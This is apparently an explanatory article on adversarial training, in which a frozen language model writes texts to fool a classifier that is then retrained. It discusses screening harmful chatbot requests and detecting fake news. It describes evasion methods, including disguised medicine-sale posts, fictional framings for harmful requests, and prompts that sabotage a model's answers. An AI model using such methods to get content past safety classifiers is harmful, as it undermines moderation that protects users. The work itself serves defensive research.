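# Training a classifier against a frozen language model: the co-training design and its stability

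## The two roles, their objectives and one round of training

A text classifier sorts writing into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or requests an assistant may carry out and requests it should refuse. Classifiers tend to fail on text unlike their training data, so people trying to evade one have good reason to write such text. In adversarial training, a language model takes the place of those people. It writes texts meant to fool the classifier, someone checks which texts really belong to the forbidden class, the classifier trains on the checked texts, and the language model tries again.

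In one version of this arrangement, only the classifier is trained. The language model that attacks it keeps its released weights and adapts only because its input changes from one attempt to the next. The attacking model is the *adversary* and the classifier is the *judge* (also called the "detector", "guard" or "discriminator" in the literature). The *labeller* is the person, program or other model that supplies the true class of a text.

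### Weights and prompts

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on the prompt, which is the text that goes in. A *frozen* model's weights never change, so its behaviour varies only with the prompt and the random draw of tokens.

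Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model. A developer runs the model on examples with known answers and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For a single example, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The software then uses the gradient to work out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats the process many times. The examples are no longer needed after training because what the model learned from them is stored in its weights.

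In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The prompt contains examples followed by the new case, and the model continues the pattern. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The comparison is roughly right, except that the prompt must include the examples again for every new case.

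How a fixed function can behave as though it had learned is less mysterious than it sounds. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the representation of the current one, and a later layer multiplies the mixture by a fixed weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output without the examples in the prompt and *a* + *δ* the output with them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the examples have the same effect as deleting them and changing the matrix by

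$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

because then (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *W*(*a* + *δ*). The computer never calculates Δ*W*. It differs from token to token, and it disappears when the examples leave the prompt. So a frozen adversary has no memory of the contest outside its prompt.

Whether fine-tuning or in-context learning works better depends on the task. Ghosh and colleagues taught artificial grammars to 18 open models and found that fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the same language, while the two methods did equally well on strings from a different language. In-context learning also varied considerably between models. By contrast, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that, given the same data, models often generalised more flexibly from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning.

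### One round

Suppose a classified-ads site forbids offers to sell prescription medicines. Its judge is a small language model, already fine-tuned on some old posts, that returns a probability *p* that a post breaks the rule. The site hides any post with *p* above 0.5. A positive is a post that actually breaks the rule.

1. The adversary writes fifty posts. Its prompt asks for disguised offers and shows a few that have worked. One of the fifty reads: "Clearing out my aunt's bathroom cabinet, most of it still sealed. Can send a list, cash on collection."
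2. The judge scores each post. The cabinet post gets 0.2 and passes.
3. The labeller, a human moderator, reads all fifty and finds 30 real offers and 20 harmless posts. Harmless ones turn up because the adversary sometimes overdoes the disguise and writes a post that is simply about tidying a bathroom. The judge has passed 12 of the 30 offers and flagged 5 of the 20 harmless posts, so it is wrong on 17 of 50. This share, here 34%, is the *fooling rate*.
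4. The site's engineers add all fifty posts, with the moderator's labels, to the older training data and fine-tune the judge on the lot.
5. The 12 missed offers go into the adversary's prompt, with an instruction to write posts like them on other subjects. This is the *prompt update*, and the next round starts from it.

O'Neill, Miller and colleagues (2023) ran essentially this loop in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, with GPT-3.5 as the adversary and a small fine-tuned judge. The adversary's prompt now lists the cabinet trick as a success, although the judge has just trained on it. In every round, the adversary works from results against the previous judge.

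### Two objectives that are not opposites

Let the adversary write *N* texts in a round. Text *i* has true label *yᵢ* (1 for a positive, 0 otherwise), and *ŷᵢ* is the judge's verdict. O'Neill and colleagues give the adversary the score

$$S_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i = 1 \text{ and } \hat{y}_i = 0\,]$$

which counts the positives that the judge passes. In the example it is 12/50, or 0.24. Dividing by the 30 positives instead gives 0.40, the share of real offers that get through. The choice of divisor matters more than it seems to. Under the second version an adversary could write 49 harmless posts and one successful offer and score a perfect 1; under the first it would score 0.02.

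"Maximise" is used loosely here. The operators put successful examples in the prompt and rely on the model to produce more like them, without differentiating the score.

The judge's loss is the cross-entropy over all *M* labelled texts so far, old data included:

$$L_J = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

O'Neill and colleagues print the second logarithm without the "1 −", evidently by mistake. The cabinet post, a positive scored at 0.2, adds 1.61 to the sum before averaging, and a harmless post scored at 0.7 adds 1.20.

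The game is not zero-sum, because one side's loss is not always the other's gain. Flagging the harmless post, for example, adds 1.20 to the judge's loss but earns the adversary nothing. A judge that flagged every post would hold the adversary's score at zero, but the site would be empty. Only the second term of the judge's loss discourages this, and it has an effect only where the training data contain harmless texts, especially ones that look like attacks. The adversary's objective doesn't reward writing these, so they appear only by accident, when the adversary disguises an attack so heavily that it is no longer harmful, or when the operators add them deliberately.

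The adversary's successes are likely to share surface features. If a dozen missed offers mention sealed packets and cash on collection, the easiest way for fine-tuning to lower the loss may be to raise *p* whenever those words occur, and the classifier could then flag a harmless offer of a sealed kettle. Classifiers that screen for prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into a model's input) already behave like this. *InjecGuard* (2024) documents two that flag a harmless sentence because it contains the word "ignore". *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that a single word common in attack data raised refusals by 40–50%, while matched control words had no such effect. Neither result comes from an adversarial loop, but the loop creates the same conditions.

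The direct remedy is to balance the training data. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has a frozen adversary write requests for both permitted and forbidden actions, and fine-tunes the judge on equal numbers of each. It also compares a run in which the adversary's stock of strategies grew with one in which it stayed fixed. The growing stock cut successful attacks on familiar kinds of scenario by 24.1% and raised wrongful blocks by 0.75 percentage points, or about four more mistakes on the 535 harmless test episodes. This result, from one matched pair of runs, suggests that an adapting adversary causes few extra wrongful blocks when the data are balanced. The comparison did not cover unbalanced data.

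### Why the judge's gradient does not reach the adversary

The best-known contest between two models is the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, likened to counterfeiters and police. A generator *G* turns random noise *z* into, say, an image. A discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. Both work on a single quantity,

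$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where *x* ranges over real images. *D* moves to raise it and *G* to lower it, so here the objectives are exact opposites, at least on paper. In practice Goodfellow and colleagues recommend that *G* maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)), since the original objective gives almost no gradient while the generator is still bad, and with that change the game stops being zero-sum too.

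The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. An image is a list of brightness values, and differentiating *D* shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise *D*'s estimate that the image is real. Applying the chain rule through *G* then gives the gradient for each of its weights.

The labels also differ. In a GAN, every generated image counts as fake because of its origin, so no labeller is needed. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs *p*_data/(*p*_data + *p*_G), the share of real images among all images of that kind. When the generator matches the data perfectly, this equals ½ everywhere. The discriminator then does no better than chance, but the generator is the intended product. On the classified-ads site, an offer of pills remains an offer of pills however naturally it reads, so the classifier can stay accurate, and it is the model the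 operators want to keep.

Gradients cannot pass from the discriminator to the generator through text. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) pointed out that the generator has to be differentiable and therefore cannot output words. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a small change to the generator's weights either leaves the word it draws unchanged or switches it to a different word, so there is no gradient to follow. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem with reinforcement learning. It uses the discriminator's score for a finished sentence as a reward and adjusts the generator's weights to make sentences with higher rewards more likely.

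That still requires access to the weights. Many strong models are available only through an API, an online interface that returns text and perhaps some probabilities, so their users cannot compute gradients or update the weights. Instead, the adversary can receive the judge's verdict or score in its prompt. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024), for example, the adversary reads a list of earlier rewriting instructions, each with a score for how badly it confused the detector, and proposes a new instruction. These scores carry far less information than a gradient because they rank the attempts without indicating which words to change.

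### Prompts on one side, on both, or on neither

If one player can learn through its prompt, so can the other. Do, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, built a game in which no weights change at all. A generator answers questions under a prompt *U*, and a discriminator under a prompt *V* guesses whether an answer came from the dataset or from the generator. The objective has the same form as Goodfellow's, with the prompts as the things to optimise:

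$$\min_U \max_V \; J(D_V, G_U)$$

A third language model, the prompt modifier, takes the place of a gradient. It proposes five variants of the discriminator's instruction, and the algorithm keeps the one that raises *J* most, if any does. The algorithm does the same for each worked example in the discriminator's prompt, and then for the generator's prompt, where it keeps whatever lowers *J* most. Three such passes with five data points each raised ChatGPT's score from 71.0% to 74.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and from 79.4% to 82.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With five data points per pass, going from three passes to five lowered every validation score on both models that Do and colleagues tuned this way. They also prove that the game converges, but the proof assumes that the modifier can find the globally best prompt, which is most of what one would want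 to know.

As in an ordinary generative adversarial network, the aim here is a better generator, and the discriminator is only a means to that end. The frozen-adversary design keeps the prompt-only attacker but trains the judge and retains it after training. Other projects train both sides. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) trains a single language model as both generator and discriminator, while *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) trains two players to produce the DuoGuard moderation models.

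| | Judge changes through its prompt | Judge changes through its weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary changes through its prompt** | Do and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues; Park and colleagues; Shang and colleagues |
| **Adversary changes through its weights** | – | Goodfellow and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; Wu and colleagues; *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* |

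The empty cell would pair a trained attacker with a judge that only reads notes, which is an odd choice if the goal is a good judge.

### What freezing the adversary buys, and what it costs

Researchers sometimes freeze the adversary because they have no way to fine-tune it. O'Neill and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, and were looking at open models as a replacement. But freezing also has advantages. Training one large model takes less compute than training two, though the saving is partly offset because the frozen adversary has to process its examples again every time it generates text. A frozen model also keeps the fluency its developer gave it, whereas a model trained to exploit a judge's errors can drift towards strings no person would type. Freezing also means that the project leaves behind no purpose-built attack model that could leak. The file of successful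 attacks could still leak, but the judge has already trained on those.

The first drawback is that the adversary's prompt cannot usefully grow forever. Every model in *CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from supplied material, did worse as the material got longer. GPT-5.1 held up best and still solved only 16.2% of tasks beyond 32,000 tokens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found a decline even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and no distractions remained. After enough rounds, someone must therefore choose which past successes to show the adversary.

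A frozen adversary may also refuse to write the examples. *ToxiLab* (2024) prompted small open models to write hateful posts as training data for a classifier. Gemma-7B refused outright, and two LLaMA models produced usable text at most 10% of the time. Mistral and Vicuna complied in at least 85% of cases, but their output was often repetitive, and prompted models in general tended to write abuse too obvious to teach a classifier much. Some of these shortcomings can only be fixed by changing the adversary's weights. Fine-tuning Mistral on real examples raised the resulting classifier's F1 score (which combines how many positives it catches with how often its flags are correct) from 0.534 to 0.835 on sexual content. The gain on hate speech was much smaller, from 0.608 to 0.672 at best, and the score on self-harm hardly improved unless GPT-generated examples were included.

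It is hard to say in general how much a prompt update can change the adversary's attacks. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that examples in a prompt help a model with new instances of problems it met in training, but not with new kinds of problem. This suggests that a prompt update selects from the attacks the model can already produce. A large current model can produce a wide range of attacks, and the more immediate danger may be that the training loop uses so few of them. O'Neill and colleagues told their adversary to vary its topics and style, but it often kept to a narrow range, perhaps because those prompts had worked before.

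## GPT-3.5 as adversary and a small fine-tuned judge

The loop on the classified-ads site simplifies one that O'Neill and colleagues built to screen requests to chatbots. They wanted a judge that could separate requests a chatbot should refuse, some of which look innocent, from those that merely touch on a contentious subject. For example, they class a request for a list of pirate film sites to avoid as "problematic", but a question about why genetic engineering might benefit developing countries as acceptable. In earlier projects, people had to write the adversarial examples themselves, whereas O'Neill and colleagues had a language model write them and people only label them.

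### The set-up

The judge was ada, a small OpenAI model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and the adversary was GPT-3.5, a much stronger OpenAI model. O'Neill and colleagues first fine-tuned ada for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on 150 requests, half of which expert annotators considered problematic.

In each of the five rounds that followed, GPT-3.5 received a description of its job, a list of earlier requests that the judge had passed but a human had called problematic, and instructions to write a similar request on a different topic. This list grew from round to round. The judge and a human annotator then classified the new request. After 50 of these exchanges, the researchers added all the new requests to the training data, with the human labels, and fine-tuned the current version of ada for another five epochs. By the end, the training data had grown from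 150 requests to 400.

Annotators also discarded requests when GPT-3.5 produced gibberish or refused to write anything harmful, and the round continued until it had 50 usable requests. O'Neill and colleagues report that refusals were rare. They also concede that some of the labels ada learned from are debatable. In round five, for instance, an annotator accepted a question about how to build a gene-editing kit at home, which the request presented as research for a science-fiction series.

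The test set was a fixed set of 100 requests, chosen in the same way as the original 150. This was a good choice because it measures whether training against GPT-3.5 helps the judge with requests that people selected. If the test set had been more GPT-3.5 output, the judge could have raised its score by learning patterns specific to GPT-3.5.

### The scores

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
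|---|---|---|---|
| ada after initial fine-tuning | 80.0% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| after round 1 | 94.4% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| after round 2 | 95.2% | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| after round 3 | 95.5% | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| after round 4 | 97.5% | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| after round 5 | 98.1% | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.5% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are problematic, and recall is the share of problematic requests that the judge flags. From the first round on, ada wrongly flagged almost no harmless requests in the test set, so the loop did not simply make the judge block more. But the test set had only 50 or 60 harmless requests, so even a judge that wrongly flagged none of them could have a true error rate of about 5% on such requests.

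Before any fine-tuning, ada's accuracy was 44%. Its reported precision of 0.44 and recall of 0.00 cannot both be right, because a judge with no correct flags has a precision that is either zero or undefined. The recall is probably a misprint. If ada labelled every request problematic, its recall would be 1.00, and its accuracy and precision would both equal the share of problematic requests in the test. GPT-4's precision, recall and accuracy also imply that this share was about 44%, so a judge that always answered "harmless" would have scored about 56%. Ada's 44% therefore probably reflects the mix of requests in the test, not its ability to judge them.

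O'Neill and colleagues also tested the final judge on Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. It scored 59%, only nine points better than guessing, since the reported precision and recall imply that about half the comments were toxic. But its earlier training did help when it was fine-tuned further. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Jigsaw comments, the judge reached 88%, while a fresh copy of ada fine-tuned on the same comments reached 82%.

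### Is the gain real, and is it the adversary's?

A score out of 100 carries a fair amount of sampling error. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for 85% on 100 items is 3.6 percentage points. A 95% interval (Wilson's version, which behaves better near 100%) runs from about 71% to 87% for a score of 80, from 77% to 91% for 85, and from 93% to 99% for 98. So the improvement from 80 to 98 is far too large to be luck, and so is the final judge's lead over GPT-4.

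The gain after round one, however, could be due to chance. The number of correct answers rose by about four between the end of round one and the end of round five. Even if the extra training corrected four mistakes and introduced none, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

The scores also do not fit a single pass through a test of about 100 requests. A score of 98.1% is impossible on exactly 100 questions, and scores as close as 95.2% and 95.5% require at least 250. O'Neill and colleagues may have averaged several passes. They left the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) at its default, so the judge's answers could have varied between passes. However, they do not explain the scores, and averaging repeated passes would not remove the error that comes from having only 100 requests.

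The experiment doesn't show whether the adversary caused ada's improvement. Ada's training data grew by 250 labelled requests, and there was no control run with 250 requests written without regard to the judge's mistakes. The gain could therefore have come from having more examples of any sort, since a classifier trained on 150 texts can usually still learn a lot from another 50. A suitable control would have used tricky requests from GPT-3.5, written without seeing past successes, then labelled and used to train ada for the same number of epochs.

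The timing of the gain fits that explanation. Of the 18.1 points, 14.4 came in round one, when the adversary had the fewest successes to copy. But the adversary could still be responsible for the gain, because the judge was also weakest then and its useful mistakes were easiest to find. Both explanations predict a large gain early and smaller gains later. It seems unlikely that ada just needed more passes over the old data, since its accuracy stopped improving after about five epochs of the initial fine-tuning.

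The Jigsaw comparison has the same gap. It compares the final judge with an ada model trained without any problematic requests, but the useful baseline would be one trained with only the original 150.

Two statements in O'Neill and colleagues' abstract also conflict with the rest of the paper. The abstract calls the adversary fine-tuned, but their method changes only the judge's weights. It also describes the problematic test requests as ones that GPT-4 had failed to detect, yet GPT-4 caught 74% of them. Maybe only some of the requests were chosen because GPT-4 had missed them. If any were, that selection lowered GPT-4's score in the comparison. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage anyway, because it apparently had to guess which requests these particular annotators would consider problematic, while ada had trained on hundreds of their decisions.

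### The fooling matrix

Test accuracy measures only the judge. To follow both sides, O'Neill and colleagues drew up what they call a fooling matrix. It is an early example of a cross-play matrix, a table that tests every saved version of the adversary against every saved version of the judge. Since GPT-3.5's weights never change, its "versions" are prompts with different numbers of past successes in them. Here is a small matrix with invented fooling rates:

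| | Judge after round 1 | Judge after round 2 | Judge after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversary with 5 examples** | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| **Adversary with 15 examples** | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| **Adversary with 30 examples** | 55% | 35% | 25% |

The adversary is the same along each row and the judge is the same down each column, so falling numbers along a row mean that the judge is improving, and rising numbers down a column mean that the adversary is improving. During training the operators see only the diagonal, which falls from 40% to 30% to 25%. The adversary gets stronger in every column, but the diagonal falls because the judge improves faster. Someone who saw only the diagonal could wrongly conclude that the adversary was getting worse.

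In the real matrix the fooling rate falls from left to right, and the judge improves rapidly after two rounds of fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the judge improved, at least against this one adversary, but it is much less clear that the adversary did. O'Neill and colleagues write in the caption that the rates fall across both rows and columns, and take this as a sign that both models improved. But if the rates fall down a column, extra examples made the adversary *worse* at fooling the same judge. Their main text says the judge improved faster than the adversary, which assumes that the adversary improved at all.

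The updated prompt might not have helped, for two reasons. The examples added in later rounds had worked on later judges and might not work on an earlier one, and a long list of similar successes could limit GPT-3.5 to a few themes. Whether the update helps is important because it is the only difference between this design and asking GPT-3.5 for 250 tricky requests at once.

### Can a prompt stand in for a gradient?

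O'Neill and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect the adversary to improve. They call in-context learning a proxy for the weight updates that GPT-3.5 never receives. They rely on research with transformers trained to do linear regression, mainly *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022).

Suppose the prompt holds pairs of numbers (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) and a new *x* whose *y* is missing. A linear model predicts *y* = *wx*. Start from *w* = 0 and take one gradient step of size *η* on the squared error ½Σ(*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)². The new weight is *η*Σ*yᵢxᵢ*, so the prediction becomes

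$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i\, x)$$

A simplified attention layer computes the same sum. It multiplies the new *x* by each *xᵢ* to measure how well they match, then adds up the *yᵢ* weighted by those products. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and a new *x* of 3, the result is 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3. The right answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there, and a second step reaches 4.5. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes research showing that stacked attention layers can each perform one such step.

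A transformer can run gradient descent on a very small model inside itself, but it is a much bigger claim that GPT-3.5 does anything like this when its prompt lists a dozen successful attacks. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) separate the two claims in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* and find little support for the bigger one. The construction that implements gradient descent in a transformer needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the matrices of LLaMA, an open language model, are far less sparse. Shuffling the examples in a prompt also changes the model's predictions, which would not happen under gradient descent on a batch, because it averages over the examples.

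Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B the same few examples through its prompt and through fine-tuning, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. These predictions agreed less between the two methods than between two orderings of the same prompt. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence of the two methods remains an open hypothesis, which seems fair. The effect of ordering also suggests that the order of the adversary's past successes may affect what it writes next.

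The main evidence from ordinary language tasks had come from Dai and colleagues, who found that prompts and fine-tuning push a model's internal activity in similar directions. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement on untrained models, which cannot learn in context. On one of the two measures, the untrained models scored about as high as trained ones. On the other, the trained model scored well above the untrained one on one sentiment dataset (0.31 against 0.05) but level with it on an inference task.

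Deutch and colleagues add a structural objection. Examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers below it, while a gradient carries information back from the layers above. When they altered gradient descent to respect this, the average similarity on the first measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Even for linear regression, the matter is in dispute. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

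Dherin and colleagues proved an exact identity between examples in a prompt and a change to a weight matrix, but it does not settle the question. They point out that one can write any series of weight changes as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss, so the gradient form alone carries little information. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the identity to the architectures of the Llama and Gemma models, but the equivalent weight change still differs for every token, unlike the change that fine-tuning makes.

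A model can also learn things from data in its prompt that it doesn't learn from fine-tuning on the same data. In one experiment in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, the data described fictional celebrities, some of them only in sentences that put the name first. When a fine-tuned model had to name one of these celebrities from the description alone, it almost never picked the right name. A model given the whole dataset in its prompt was right nearly every time.

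None of this invalidates the design, because the adversary only needs to write better attacks after feedback than before, not to imitate fine-tuning. Whether it does so should be measured, ideally down the columns of a fooling matrix. O'Neill and colleagues did measure in-context learning on the judge's task, by giving GPT-3.5 more and more labelled requests and having it classify the test set. Its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random problematic request above a random harmless one) peaked in the low 0.90s, compared with 0.98 for the fine-tuned ada. They conclude that in-context learning is less efficient than fine-tuning for this task, which is in tension with using it as a proxy for fine-tuning.

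### Prompt optimisation compared with weight training

Since then, researchers have compared the two routes on a much larger scale, though mostly on tasks with a fixed goal and no opponent. The best case for prompts comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a program that improves a model's instructions by trial and error. It runs the current instructions on a few tasks, then shows another language model a record of what happened, including the scores and any explanation of the failures. That model proposes a revision, and GEPA keeps the revision if it scores higher on the same tasks.

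Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA against GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights to make its better-than-average answers more likely. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score over six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GRPO made 24,000 attempts at each benchmark, and GEPA made between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO scored higher only on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 38 to GEPA's 32.

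GEPA's advantage comes partly from learning from text. A compiler's error message, for example, identifies the mistake, while a score of zero shows only that there was one. The adversary in O'Neill and colleagues' loop gets less information, because its prompt lists requests that got past the judge without indicating why they did or why others failed.

Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to attack a model, by rewarding it when the target model failed. It found a short set of instructions, padded with trivia about honey and the Nile, that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%. The model often copied the answer placeholder without filling it in. So searching over prompts alone can find strong attacks, at least against a target that doesn't change.

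Later results are less favourable to GEPA. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares several optimisers on five models and seven benchmarks, with few attempts allowed. GEPA averaged 59.9, against 59.0 for the original prompts. The paper's own method reached 63.5, so larger gains were possible.

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, arguing that prompts alone typically cannot match weight training. GEPA's lead author is one of them, which makes the claim somewhat more credible. They alternate between improving the prompts with GEPA and training the weights with reinforcement learning, then test the parts separately. On a hard fact-checking benchmark, the improved prompts alone solved 10.6% of cases, the trained weights alone 11.6%, and both together 21.2%. In mathematics, almost all of the gain, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from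 the weights. The test slightly disadvantages the prompts, because they were developed alongside the changing weights but tested with the original ones.

The one clear advantage of prompts was speed. Tiwari and colleagues found that on a puzzle the untrained model almost never solved, weight training alone made no progress for about 250 steps, but adding prompt updates led to progress after about 50.

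An adversary has to adapt quickly because the judge changes every round, but what it learns about one judge also has to help against the next. Prompt-based methods look weaker on this second requirement. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on a series of changing tasks. One prompt-based method, GEPA, improved performance on questions about financial reports by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. In general, the prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each stage but did badly on later ones. An adversary should lose less between rounds, since successive judges have far more in common than finance and biology do.

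The lessons may carry over badly because the prompts become too specific to past tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 over two phases of work on command-line tasks. Much of the new text referred to particular tasks by name and included exact file paths and error messages. An adversary's list of past successes is just as specific, and the judge has already trained on every item in it.

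### An adversary that repeats itself

This may help to explain why GPT-3.5 often kept to a narrow range of requests even though O'Neill and colleagues had told it to vary its topics and style. They suspected that it was reusing what had already worked, and their instructions gave it some reason to by also asking for requests similar to past successes. They give no figure for how narrow the range was, though researchers who train the adversary's weights have since measured this kind of narrowing. They also plotted the requests on a two-dimensional map that placed similar ones close together, and found the problematic requests fairly well separated from the rest. That separation would make the requests easier for ada to classify, and might partly explain its rapid progress.

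GEPA had a similar problem. When Agrawal and colleagues had it always revise the best prompt so far, it found one good strategy early and used the rest of its budget trying and failing to improve it. They instead kept every prompt that did best on at least one task, dropped those that another prompt beat across the board, and chose among the rest at random, favouring prompts that led on more tasks. This doubled the average gain across four benchmarks, from 6.1 points to 12.4.

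The same idea would suit an adversary. Operators could keep the most successful request of each type, such as a fictional framing or a question supposedly asked to avoid a danger, and draw the adversary's examples from the whole collection. O'Neill and colleagues propose a simpler approach for future work, either a measure of variety or a penalty for repetition. They worry that a judge trained on a narrow set of attacks may be weak against others. Their test could easily miss such a weakness because it held only 100 requests, all single messages, which people had chosen in the same way as the 150 that ada started from.

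## AdStyle: rewriting instructions searched against a fake-news detector

O'Neill and colleagues needed a person to read every request their adversary wrote. Fake-news detection can avoid this because the training articles already have labels. If a language model changes a false article's style but not its claims, the article stays false, so the rewrite can keep the original's label. Park and colleagues' system, AdStyle, relies on this. It uses a frozen GPT-3.5 to search for rewriting instructions that confuse a fake-news detector, then trains the detector (the judge here) on the rewritten articles.

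### SheepDog's fixed prompts

AdStyle extends an earlier system that used fixed rewriting instructions. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. On one dataset, the rewriting cut the F1 score of RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to detect fake news, from 82% to 52%.

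Their defence, SheepDog, trains the judge on articles rewritten in four tones, "objective and professional", "neutral", "emotionally triggering" and "sensational". GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a sober tone and once in a lurid one. The loss rewards the right verdict on the original and penalises the judge for giving the rewrites a different verdict. It also trains the judge to predict what is wrong with a fake article, such as a lack of credible sources, but nearly all the improvement under attack comes from the rewrites. On the same dataset, SheepDog scored 86% under attack with the rewrites and 53% without them, about the same as plain RoBERTa.

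SheepDog's adversary gets no feedback, and Park and colleagues worry that a judge could memorise a fixed set of conversions. Later evidence gives this worry some support. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) used a language model to rewrite articles with positive, negative or neutral sentiment while keeping the facts. After neutral rewriting, SheepDog correctly classified only 7% of the real articles in GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, even though "neutral" was one of its training tones. The damage was much milder on PolitiFact, a collection of political news, where F1 fell from 90% to 83%.

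### One round of the search

1. GPT-3.5 reads a list of earlier rewriting instructions with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and proposes new ones that should differ from all of them and score better. The list starts with SheepDog's four tones. Each round produces 30 candidates.
2. GPT-3.5 applies every candidate to a random sample of 30 training articles, which makes 900 trial rewrites. The current judge rates each rewrite, and the ratings determine the candidate's score.
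3. A language model compares the rewrites with the originals. The share of pairs that it considers to have the same meaning is the candidate's coherency.
4. The program picks three candidates that confuse the judge, preserve meaning and differ from one another.
5. GPT-3.5 applies these three to the whole training set. The judge trains for one epoch on the originals and the rewrites, and the three instructions join the list.

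This process repeats for ten rounds. PolitiFact has roughly 620 training articles, so each round adds about 1,860 rewrites, which would be tedious to label by hand.

The fourth step combines its three criteria geometrically. BERT, another small language model, turns each text into a vector. For each instruction, the program subtracts the average vector of the 30 originals from the average vector of their rewrites. The result shows the direction in which the instruction moves the text. The program shortens this vector if the instruction barely confuses the judge or often changes the meaning. It then chooses three vectors using a routine from k-means clustering, which is more likely to pick points far from those already chosen. The shortened vectors lie near zero and therefore near one another, so the routine is unlikely to choose several of them.

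The search adapts a method that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* to find instructions that raise a model's test scores. They also tested whether the search needed feedback on how earlier instructions had scored. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they asked for 50 instructions at once, and none beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8%. When they fed scores back after every eight instructions, the search had found one that scored 76.3% by the fifth step.

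AdStyle's detector changes every round, unlike the fixed target Yang and colleagues searched against, so an old score can mislead. In their introduction, Park and colleagues describe scoring the whole list of instructions before each search, which would keep the scores up to date. But the caption to their overview diagram refers to scores from the previous round, which would leave AdStyle a round behind, like O'Neill and colleagues' loop.

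### Aiming for confusion

The score of an instruction *c* is

$$s_c = \lvert 0.5 - \mathrm{AUC}_c \rvert$$

where the AUC comes from the judge's ratings of the rewritten articles, and lower is better for the adversary. Suppose there are three fake and three real articles, and the judge rates how likely each is to be fake:

| | Ratings of the fakes | Ratings of the real articles | AUC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
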